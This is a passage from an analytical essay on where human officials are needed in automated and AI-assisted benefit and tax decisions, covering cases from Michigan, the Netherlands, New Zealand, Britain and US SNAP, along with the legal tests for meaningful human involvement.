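These criteria are of little use unless something brings the case to an official. The EDPS cautions that an automated system often cannot detect when a case exceeds its capabilities, so designers have to build in the handover. One of its examples is an eligibility system that alerts a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. A confidence score alone is not enough, since a model can give a high score to a record that belongs to someone else. Agencies therefore also need triggers that do not depend on the model, such as a claimant's request to speak to someone.

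### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

Several of the criteria point towards a design in which software can approve a claim but only an official can refuse one. DWP's advances system works roughly like this. The rationale is that a wrong approval mostly costs the agency, which has auditors and fraud teams to look for it, whereas a wrong refusal falls on a claimant who may have no money to live on while challenging it.

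The design changes what officials see. In this invented example, software approves 7,000 of 10,000 claims:

| | Entitled | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Approved by software | 6,930 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Left for officials | 1,570 | 1,430 | 3,000 |

Officials now have 3,000 claims to read instead of 10,000, but 48% of the claimants in their pile are not entitled, compared with 15% of all claimants. An official who spends months on that pile may come to expect a refusal, even though more than half of the people in it qualify. The software has made no recommendation on these claims, but its failure to approve them still works as a hint. Mixing in ordinary claims, as DWP does with a control group, weakens the hint and gives officials practice on straightforward cases.

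The 1,570 entitled people in the manual queue also wait longer. If the software approves employees with one steady job and leaves the self-employed for officials, the agency has created a fast service and a slow one without deciding to. For a person with no savings, a six-week delay can do as much harm as a refusal that a tribunal later overturns. The agency would need to set a time limit for the manual queue and check which groups end up in it.

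An approval can also include an adverse decision. If a claimant asks for £700 towards rent and the software awards £450, the letter may still say the claim was approved. Any award below the full amount claimed should go to an official. Otherwise, the agency could automate most of its partial refusals by classing them as approvals.

Treasuries raise a different objection, that automatic approval invites fraud because people can learn which answers get through. The number of wrong approvals in the example could rise above 70 if applicants share what works. Random checks before payment would limit this, but they would delay payments to some honest claimants. The asymmetric design still seems the better starting point for subsistence benefits, because a wrongly refused person loses far more than the agency loses on a wrong payment. It is less suitable for large one-off grants that the agency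 could never recover.

### Where legislation draws the line

Under Germany's general rule, whether a case needs a human depends on the kind of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding ruling on an individual case, such as a permit or a refusal) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the leeway that courts leave to an authority in certain judgements, such as marking an exam. The same conditions apply whether the software approves or refuses an application.

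Most German benefit claims fall under a different provision, because social benefits have their own procedural code. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the claimant has supplied that the automatic process would miss. The rule for benefits therefore depends less on the legal category of the decision than on whether the claimant has told the agency something unusual, and it protects claimants well if someone reads what they write in the form's free-text box.

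In Canada, the level of human involvement depends on the likely impact of the system. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board amended in June 2025, covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one. A department answers a long questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels:

- **Level I:** little or no impact, brief and reversible.
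- **Level II:** moderate impact, short-term and likely to be reversible.
- **Level III:** high impact, ongoing and difficult to reverse.
- **Level IV:** very high impact, permanent and irreversible.

At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and humans must also be involved at defined points earlier in the process.

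This bases the level mainly on harm and reversibility, so departments don't have to argue over whether each decision involves discretion. But each system gets a single level, which applies to every case it handles. Losing a small supplement may be a moderate, reversible setback for most claimants and a disaster for one who is about to be evicted, yet both cases would be handled at Level II. A department can also lower its score through strong safeguards, such as consultation and data checks, which earn a deduction of 15%. A project with a raw score of 55%, which belongs in Level III, can then drop below the 50% line into Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The safeguards may well improve the system on average, but they don't give anyone the chance to notice the claimant who is about to be evicted.

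### New Zealand's broad power

New Zealand mostly lets the agency decide which stages need a human. The government's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading on 29 May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that speeds a bill through Parliament. It became an Act when it received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament.

The Ministry of Social Development could previously automate decisions only on matters that the law listed. Clause 36 of the bill as introduced removes the list. The ministry can now approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions and welfare programmes covered. It must follow a standard that covers accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, among other topics, and must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on that standard. The clause does not specify which decisions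 need a human, but the standard requires substantial human involvement in a process if the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias.

The first uses of automation are narrower than the power allows. Since 1 July 2026 the ministry has used it in reviews of two benefits for people raising children whose parents cannot care for them, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The software identifies people who are exempt from review, continues the benefit when a claimant confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it when the claimant does not respond in time. From 4 September the reform also covers removing a child from a carer's benefit at 18, unless the carer shows that the child is still in education and not financially independent. Automated handling of some medical certificates begins on 30 November,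 when that part of the Act takes effect.

The software can stop payments as well as continue them, so the design is not asymmetric. The ministry gives at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. If the claimant still does not respond, it cancels most benefits after eight weeks. An official told RNZ (2025) that the ministry did not automate sanction decisions and did not plan to. But a claimant whose payment stops because of an unanswered letter may see little difference between a suspension and a sanction.

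Ministers argue that the change will reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt, and give staff more time for people who need them. Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, promised that the ministry would automate only "simple, rules based decisions", according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Officials later told a parliamentary committee that using the tools was a "no-brainer", as the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reports. The ministry has also ruled out generative AI such as ChatGPT. It expects the wider package, which includes an earlier law on reviews, to save a net NZ$158 million over five years.

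The Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March called the power a "carte blanche". His party argues that a computer cannot judge whether the rules fit a person's situation or weigh what a refusal will do to them (Green Party, 2026). Helen White of the Labour Party complained that the government had blacked out the part of its impact statement explaining what problem the bill was meant to solve. The Ministry of Social Development itself disclosed that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

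Much of this dispute is about trust. Simpson's promise would meet several of the criteria for placing humans, but a later minister could use the power differently without returning to Parliament. The German rule in section 35a puts a similar limit in the statute itself.

Events in August 2026 tested the idea that suspending a benefit for lack of a reply is a simple rule. The ministry, which already used some automation to administer the earlier law on annual reviews, suspended payments to some people who had confirmed their circumstances. The minister, Louise Upston, said the ministry had expected more people to respond online and had received paper instead, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*. The ministry apologised and paid the money back, but could not say how many people were affected. Hickey's (2026) opinion piece, *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong,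 an Apology Is Not Enough*, puts the number in the thousands, citing a later review by the ministry.

Menéndez March blamed automated decision-making, while the Public Service Association, the public service union, blamed hurried legislation and job cuts. Its *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts mean* (2026) treated the failure as one of "real people" under pressure, which more automation would make bigger. Both critics could be right about the design. A program that suspends payment when the database shows no reply depends on staff to enter the replies. When they fall behind, the program cannot distinguish a form waiting to be entered from a claimant's failure to reply, because the fact its simple rule relies on is outside the system's data.

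### Summaries and drafts

Rules about who makes the final decision do not cover the software that prepares the file, and a language model can change the outcome at that stage without recommending anything. Suppose a claimant phones in March to report that her partner has moved in, and fills in an online form about it in May. The agency overpays her until June. A model summarises the file for the official who must decide whether to impose a penalty, and writes, "The claimant reported the change in May." This is true, but it leaves out the call in March, so the official believes that she said nothing for two months.

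Word choice can have a similar effect. "Failed to provide bank statements" and "has not yet provided bank statements" describe the same gap in the file, but the first suggests fault. The order of the facts also matters, particularly to someone who reads the first paragraph and skims the rest.

An early mistake also has more time to spread. In the Canadian child welfare agency that Moon and colleagues studied, caseworkers spend the first 30 days of ongoing work with a family gathering information, then write a service plan that sets the goals for later work. If a summary from the first week misdescribes the family, the plan may repeat the mistake, and later notes may then cite the plan as if it were evidence.

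For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from the voluntary sector between June and August 2025 about AI in British local public services. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, but the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee thought the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

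This is a second-hand account of a single case, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The safeguard here was the social worker, who read the text closely and could tell that it was wrong. A colleague who later took over the case and read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

The same study suggests that agencies may not know which stages they have automated. Interviewees reported that council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one said their council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. Another insisted that AI should not make decisions about benefit payments. A council can follow that principle while its officials still base decisions on AI summaries that no procedure mentions.

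Draft decision letters raise a further problem because each one assumes an outcome. If the software picks the outcome and writes the refusal, it has made a recommendation, even if the agency calls the product a writing aid. Accepting the draft takes a minute and reversing it means starting again, so a busy official has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the claim. The agency can avoid this by having the official record the outcome and the facts that decided it before the software writes the letter.

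There are still good reasons to use such tools. Lyu and colleagues interviewed people about support for children with special educational needs. Some thought AI could provide a baseline of quality even when staff were tired, and one pointed out that an agency can monitor bias in a tool but cannot see it in a person's head. Others said parents feared that all the plans would start to look the same, even though the law requires a plan for the individual child.

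The most useful protection for summaries is probably to link each statement to the page it came from and require officials to open that page before relying on the statement against the claimant. But links cannot reveal what the summary omits. In the example of the March phone call, the link would lead to a genuine form from May. Before making an adverse decision, an official therefore needs to look through the original file, or at least ask the claimant whether the account is complete. The EDPS suggests that organisations should treat a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The same presumption would make sense for a summary that officials use in place of the file.

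### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software perform all four functions through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it launched in October 2013. A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers. One formula spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who lost a job after a few weeks could appear to have been earning while claiming. The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that former claimants had little reason to open. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS determined that they had committed fraud. The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four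 times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud depends on intent, which neither an average of quarterly earnings nor an unopened message can establish. The finding was also adverse, and hard to reverse once the agency had taken someone's wages. By almost every criterion for deciding where a human is needed, an official should have made this decision.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. A first state review, of about 22,000 of them, put the share that were wrong at 93%. The agency published the results of a fuller review in 2017, which also covered cases where staff had played some part:

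| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

"Wrong" here means the case did not involve fraud. Some of these people had still received too much money, for instance through an honest mistake on a form.

The 41-percentage-point gap suggests that staff involvement helped, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Staff may have dealt with more of the claimants who answered the questionnaire, or with cases where the evidence of fraud was already stronger. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to one step in an otherwise automated process.

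Staff who came in after the software had gathered and analysed the information could carry over its mistakes, which may help explain why 44% of the fraud findings in those cases were wrong. If staff had also taken part in all the automated cases, with the same error rate, about 17,700 of the fraud findings in the automated cases would still have been wrong.

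## When AI selects people for investigation

Michigan's software both selected people and ruled that they had committed fraud. At most agencies, a risk model or another tool selects a claim and an official investigates it. These agencies can truthfully say that no software decides about anybody's money. But the people the software selects must send bank statements and answer questions that other claimants never face, and officials see few people the software didn't select.

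### Whether selection is itself a decision

In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary responsible for tax asked the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether automated selection of tax returns needed new legislation. Its reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), interprets Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority had not investigated how any agency used its tools, so it made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

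It read "decision" as broadly as the EU Court of Justice had in SCHUFA, to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Sending a tax return to a human checker is such a choice. That choice usually also rests on profiling. Suppose a rule picks out deductions above a certain amount because people who claim that much tend to make mistakes. That is profiling, because the rule applies an assumption about a group to one person. If the rule picks out the same deductions because a different tax rate applies above that amount, it only applies the law to a known fact.

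The system also profiles people it does not select. If it marks 1% of applications as risky, it has evaluated the other 99% with the same data and given them a low-risk profile. An agency therefore has to justify how it uses data about its whole caseload, even if it investigates very few people.

None of this makes selection unlawful. Selection alone does not change what anyone owes or is owed, so Article 22 applies only if its other effects are significant. To judge significance, the authority looked at what follows from being selected:

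| Usually not significant | Can be significant |
|---|---|
| A request for more information | An unannounced home visit that follows from the selection alone |
| An ordinary check that applicants can expect | A risk label that the agency keeps and that counts against the person later |
| A longer wait for a tax assessment | Sharing the label with other public bodies |
| A higher chance that a real mistake comes to light | A substantially higher chance, year after year, of corrections and investigations |

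A one-time full audit of a self-employed person's books falls on the left. It can move to the right if one selection leads to another audit every year after.

The authority had taxpayers in mind, but a check that is ordinary for a taxpayer may have a significant effect on someone who lives on a benefit. A Universal Credit claimant who does not respond to a review can lose their payments. If a programme reviewed 100,000 correct claims and 2% of the claimants did not respond, 2,000 entitled people would be at risk of losing their payments. The authority accepts that a higher chance of serious consequences can itself be a significant effect.

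### Where the human comes in

The authority requires a human to be involved after the selection and before it has consequences. Software may sort a million returns overnight without anyone approving each selection, if an official then considers whether anything should happen to the people it picked. The official must know how the selection rule works and check whether its assumption holds in each case. If the rule picks first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official must find out whether this homeowner made one. If the computer in effect selects the people who get a home visit and the official does not know how it selects them, the authority treats the choice as fully automated, and the agency then needs specific legislation.

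Without such legislation, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens allows automated risk selection on five conditions:

- The agency has examined the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement.
- The selection has no other significant effects automatically, for instance because the agency stores or shares it.
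- The person can find out about the selection.

The second condition matters because criteria can look neutral and still pick one group too often. The authority also ruled out selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly test. It gave the weights in a neural network as an example, because a person could not use them to prove discrimination in court. A strict reading of this would exclude language models from selection.

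Under the last condition, the agency must give the reason for the selection by the time it announces its final decision. Until then, it can withhold details that would defeat the purpose of the check if disclosed.

A tax return that no rule picks out leads to an automatic assessment, which has a legal effect. The authority nevertheless held that this assessment does not rest on profiling, because the amount comes from the taxpayer's own figures and other known facts. That reasoning works for someone who gets what she declared, but it is less reassuring for a taxpayer who forgot a deduction, since her low-risk profile means that nobody will look. The authority partly addresses this elsewhere in the opinion, saying that agencies should automatically flag signs of mistakes that hurt the citizen as well as mistakes that cost the state money.

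The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt objected that the five conditions do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling, which is the question under Article 22. She also argued that the authority had overlooked the right to respect for private life, which a state may restrict only on the basis of law. Her second objection is more serious because it concerns the profiling itself, so a later human check would not resolve it.

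On 1 July 2025, the government answered MPs' questions about her article (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). It said the conditions apply to selection that falls outside Article 22, and agreed that interference with private life needs a clear and foreseeable law. It also said that, as far as it knew, agencies used risk selection only to judge whether they needed to act, and consequences came only after meaningful human involvement. It refused to publish all profiling algorithms because it thought the opinion had removed the need for a list of possibly unlawful ones.

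### The childcare benefits scandal

An earlier Dutch case shows how the step from AI selection to human review can go wrong. From 2013, the tax administration used a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. An official had to review the high-scoring applications by hand but was not told why the model had scored them highly.

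The official therefore had a suspicion but no specific reason for it that could be tested. Childcare benefit required a lot of paperwork, so a careful search of a family's file could easily turn up a missing contract or an unpaid contribution. An official who opens only flagged files can't tell whether other families' files have the same gaps, so an ordinary mistake can look like confirmation of the suspicion. The tax administration then demanded back the whole year's benefit from parents who could not account for part of the costs, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Some families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

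The model selected only some of the families caught up in the scandal. In 2014, staff on an anti-fraud team selected more than 200 families and stopped their benefit because they used the same childminding agency. Removing the model would not have helped those families. They and the families the model selected might both have been helped if officials had been required to state what they suspected each parent of, and had been free to reclaim only the amount in dispute.

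The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. In 2026, two people were still in court trying to find out whether they appeared on the tax administration's so-called blacklists, according to the Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026). The court ordered the minister to decide on their request again, partly because he had not searched a closed-off "data vault".

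### What the tax administration could show

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, asked the tax administration about its selection tools. The answers worried the authority enough that it demanded a plan in a letter dated 8 August, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). The tax administration had more than 100 such tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. The administration did not seem to check regularly for discrimination, and in some cases no human was involved or it did not know whether one was.

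An inspector's experience is a weaker basis for choosing whom to investigate than it seems, because it comes from the files she has opened. She may be right that first-time homeowners make more mistakes, but she may have opened their files because she already believed that.

The authority doesn't require human involvement when selection has no significant consequences, so the lack of a human is not always a breach. But an administration that doesn't know whether a human is involved cannot show that its tools meet the conditions. The administration had sent these answers on 17 April, more than two months before the government told MPs that, as far as it knew, a human was always involved before there were any consequences.

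The Ministerie van Financiën's internal briefing, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), lists the authority's concerns without disputing them. In the accompanying reply, the state secretary promised a plan by the 1 December 2025 deadline and welcomed the authority's guidance.

Progress since then has been slow. In a letter that became public in June 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens listed automated selection among the tax administration's problems that pose the greatest risks to citizens. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November the authority concluded that the administration fell short on ten of the twelve points it examined. The administration still could not demonstrate meaningful human involvement and did too little to prevent discrimination in its selection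 criteria. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection right everywhere.

### The trial on Universal Credit claims

Britain is testing machine learning to select cases from a much larger group of people who depend on benefit payments. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported on DWP's trial of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said the model would help staff prioritise claims and would operate under existing safeguards and equality standards. She said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

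*DWP bring in discriminatory AI to detect 'fraud'* (Freedom News, 2024) recounts similar assurances that DWP officials gave MPs in January 2024 about an earlier use of machine learning. Healey's predecessor, Peter Schofield, said that a human always made the final decision on whether to launch a fraud investigation. Neil Couling, who ran Universal Credit, said that the systems needed some bias to catch fraudsters and that DWP checked for unintended bias at three stages. He had a point, because a model that picked every kind of claim equally often would amount to random selection. But it is hard to work out which differences in selection are justified.

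Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. That alone does not prove discrimination, since rates of incorrect claims may differ between groups. A better test compares how often each group's correct claims are flagged. For example, if a model flags 8 in every 100 correct claims from British nationals and 20 in every 100 from foreign nationals, a foreign national with a correct claim is two and a half times as likely to face a review.

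To run that test, an agency needs to know who belongs to each group, which can mean using sensitive data about health or ethnicity. The Dutch authority decided that the tax administration may use such data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, as Monterie reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (2026).

DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. This is reasonable for exact thresholds, since someone who knew that the model ignored savings below a certain level could stay just under it. But protecting the system is a poor reason to tell a claimant nothing, because DWP could say that it wants to check her savings without revealing how the model weighs them.

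The researchers also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, compared with an error rate of about 24% in DWP's random national sample. If the two figures are comparable, DWP would have found as many errors by choosing claims at random. They may not be comparable, because the checks may differ in depth and in what they count as an error. The trial therefore has to measure whether DWP's selection method finds more errors than random selection. DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that doesn't show the method is better than random selection, since reviews of randomly chosen claims would have saved money too.

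### What a flag proves

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims and 3% of them are wrong. A model catches 70% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 970 | 1,180 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,730 | 8,820 |
| All claims | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,180 flagged claims, 210 (18%) are wrong, so more than four in five people who come under suspicion have made a correct claim. The model is still useful, because a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be wrong as an average one. But correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags.

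How likely a flag is to be right therefore depends on how common wrong claims are. If 24% of the claims were wrong, the same model would flag 1,680 wrong claims and 760 correct ones, so 69% of its flags would be right. An agency cannot work out this percentage from a supplier's advertised 70% detection rate alone.

Agencies can easily use the wrong figure for this calculation. DWP's overpayments came to 3.3% of benefit spending in 2024-25, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, but that is a share of money rather than of claims. In a share of claims, one that is wrong by £5 counts as much as one that is wrong by £5,000.

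An 18% chance of an error justifies reviewing a claim but not stopping the payment, because an agency that suspended all 1,180 claims would cut off 970 entitled people. That chance does not show fraud either, since many of the 210 errors may be honest mistakes by claimants or mistakes by the agency.

As with the advances model, a measured success rate is only as reliable as the officials' conclusions it is based on. In the same article, WiredGov reports that DWP incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, partly because its guidance was flawed, and will correct their cases.

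### What to tell the investigator

An investigator needs a reason for the selection that she can check, such as "the bank reports savings of £9,000 and the claim lists £2,000". She also needs to know how often flags of this kind turn out to be right, for example about 18 in 100. If she sees only a score of 87, she may take it for an 87% chance of fraud.

There is a case for telling the official less about the selection, so that she judges each claim on its merits. DWP does this with officials who review advance requests. But the Dutch authority requires officials to test the assumption behind the selection, and an official who knows nothing about the selection cannot do that.

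An agency could get most of both benefits by changing the order of work. The investigator would first do the standard check that every reviewed claim gets. She would read the reason for the selection only after recording her findings, and then follow it up.

The investigator should also avoid counting the flag as evidence. If the model picked a claim because of a £4,000 transfer, and she finds that transfer in the bank statement, she knows why the claim was flagged but still doesn't know whether it is wrong. The claimant may be able to show that the transfer was her brother repaying a loan.

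### Why some cases should be selected at random

An agency that investigates only flagged claims will not find the 90 wrong claims that the model missed. It will know that it found 210 errors, but not whether those were 70% of all errors or 20%. It also cannot calculate how often the model flags correct claims from each group, because it does not know which of the unflagged claims are correct.

The agency can estimate how many errors the system misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims, but this is slow. In a sample of 400, it would expect to find about four errors. With so few, the number missed across the whole caseload could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 225, so the agency would need to combine samples over several rounds. Reviewing 400 flagged claims instead would find about 71 errors, and almost everyone in the random sample would have their claim reviewed even though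 it was correct.

Random cases also improve the next version of the model. If investigators have always concentrated on self-employed claimants, nearly all recorded errors will be in those people's claims, and a model trained on the records will send investigators back to the same group. Errors among employees will go undetected. Reviews of randomly chosen claims break this cycle because the selection doesn't depend on anyone's earlier suspicions.

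Another weakness of strict ranking is that everyone below the cutoff has no chance of being selected. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows this mathematically for agencies that serve people in order of priority until resources run out. The paper is concerned with scarce help such as housing, where being passed over is the harm. People are usually relieved to be passed over for an investigation, but a strict cutoff also means that a dishonest claimant who learns how to score low is safe, and that nobody discovers an underpaid claimant whose case looks unremarkable. Selecting a small share of claims at random gives every claim some chance of a check. Like the control group in DWP's advances system, it also makes it harder for investigators to assume that every claim in front of them is suspect.

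Some claimants will reasonably resent being investigated for no reason specific to them. The agency owes them a light check and an explanation that it chose them at random, as DWP already gives people in its national sample. An unannounced home visit would be hard to defend for someone chosen this way.

### Checking food assistance before payment

American states are starting to use AI to find errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) before paying benefits. States run the program, which helps low-income households buy food, but the federal government has historically paid the full cost of benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of benefit costs from October 2027. What states pay at first will depend on their error rates from fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost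 Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, so states have had little time to prepare.

Marketplace, an American business news programme, reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Checking an application before payment keeps a family from running up a debt, but the family may have to wait for money to buy food.

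Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how such checks might work. He used federal data from quality control reviews, in which auditors re-examine a random sample of cases in depth, so the risk model he tested could learn from cases nobody had picked out as suspicious.

He compared three ways to direct an experienced reviewer:

- **Risk scores.** A model ranks cases by the probability of an error, and the reviewer searches parts of the highest-ranked files. Each part takes 10 minutes, with a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.
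- **AI flags.** A language model reads every file and points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that differ from the payslip. Each flag takes 5 minutes to check, with an 80% chance of correcting a real error.
- **Both.** The reviewer checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches files without flags.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above 6%. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both risk scores alone and the combined method could reach the target, risk scores typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. Flags alone fell short in places like Massachusetts because a language model cannot find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

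In this study, Chohlas-Wood generated the AI's flags from known errors, and no language model read the case files. He assumed that AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be real. He varied many assumptions, including the share of errors caught, and the combination stayed cheaper in most places. But he did not separately vary the share of flags that are real, and the result may depend heavily on it. With his figures, a reviewer spends about 8 minutes on flags for each error corrected. If only 18% of flags were real, as in the example of 10,000 claims, the reviewer would spend about 35 minutes. He calls for tests on real case documents, followed by pilots with reviewers.

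The simulation also leaves out delays and requests for extra documents, which wrong flags could increase. States have a financial reason to overlook another problem, the refusal of eligible families. The payment error rate covers only overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP, so these refusals do not raise it.

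## What makes human involvement meaningful

Under the Dutch authority's conditions, an agency can let software choose whom to investigate if an official is meaningfully involved before the choice has consequences. In Britain, the same kind of involvement keeps a benefit refusal from counting as automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities agreed that human involvement had to be more than token, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score.

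Neither the EU's GDPR nor the British version defines "meaningful". A workable definition, pieced together from regulators' guidance, is that an official considers the individual case before the decision takes effect and could realistically reach a different outcome. An agency has to meet five conditions together in the same case, because authority is of little use to an official who has no time to read the file.

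| Condition | An arrangement that meets it | One that only appears to |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | The official can award the benefit against the advice without a manager's approval | The screen has an override button, but managers tell staff not to use it |
| Ability to understand the output and its limits | Staff train on real cases that the system got wrong, and the screen shows the facts behind the advice | Staff watch a one-hour video about AI, and the screen shows a score of 87 |
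| Access to the relevant facts | The official can open the original documents and phone the claimant | The official reads a summary written by the software that proposed the refusal |
| Enough time | Managers measure how long files take to read and set the caseload to match | The policy tells officials to read every file, but the caseload leaves half the time they need |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect | A refusal waits until an official confirms it | Payment stops overnight, and an official looks at the case if the claimant complains |

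Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override the result under the rules, but not always in practice. In its TechDispatch paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the result.

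To understand the output, an official needs to know less about the mathematics than about where the system tends to go wrong, for example that its earnings data are a month old, so someone who lost a job last week still looks employed. The EDPS recommends training staff on a sample of the system's failures and on how to respond to them. It also warns that an explanation of how a system normally works may not help people recognise an unusual case the system cannot handle, and a neat explanation can even make them trust a bad recommendation more.

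An official reviewing a recommendation needs some relevant facts that the software did not use. If a record is wrong and she looks only at the system's inputs, she will repeat the system's mistake, however carefully she works.

### The British rules since February 2026

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026, contains the test of "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules do not apply to decisions made before that date.

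The old British rule, like the EU's, prohibited most significant decisions that failed the test. The new rule generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An agency that provides these safeguards can therefore refuse claims automatically without breaking this rule. The greater danger is that an agency wrongly believes its officials' involvement is meaningful. It will probably not have set up the safeguards, so it could be breaking the law with every refusal.

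Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data. An organisation then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest condition and a basis in a contract or the law. Claims for disability benefits nearly always include health data, so the quality of the official's involvement in these claims can determine whether the decision is lawful.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* has separate rules for law enforcement, which may apply when an agency investigates benefit fraud as a crime. These rules use the same test of meaningful human involvement, but count a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse. If informing the suspect would harm an investigation, the agency can omit the usual safeguards, provided that it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect may therefore suffer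 the decision's effects before anyone considers the case.

Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Article 22D of the UK GDPR gives them the same power over ordinary decisions. They could use it to settle doubtful cases, but also to declare that weak human involvement counts as meaningful.

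For now, the most detailed reading of the test is the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026. It expects the human to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

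The official should use these criteria every time she makes a decision about a person, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies. Entering the data does not count either if the software then makes the decision.

The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks as a substitute for human involvement. If officials check 5% of 10,000 automated refusals, 9,500 people still receive a refusal that nobody considered. Spot checks can show how often the system is wrong, but the EDPS points out that they usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. Under the ICO's view, an agency can still approve straightforward claims automatically and sample them afterwards, but it must treat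 those approvals as automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

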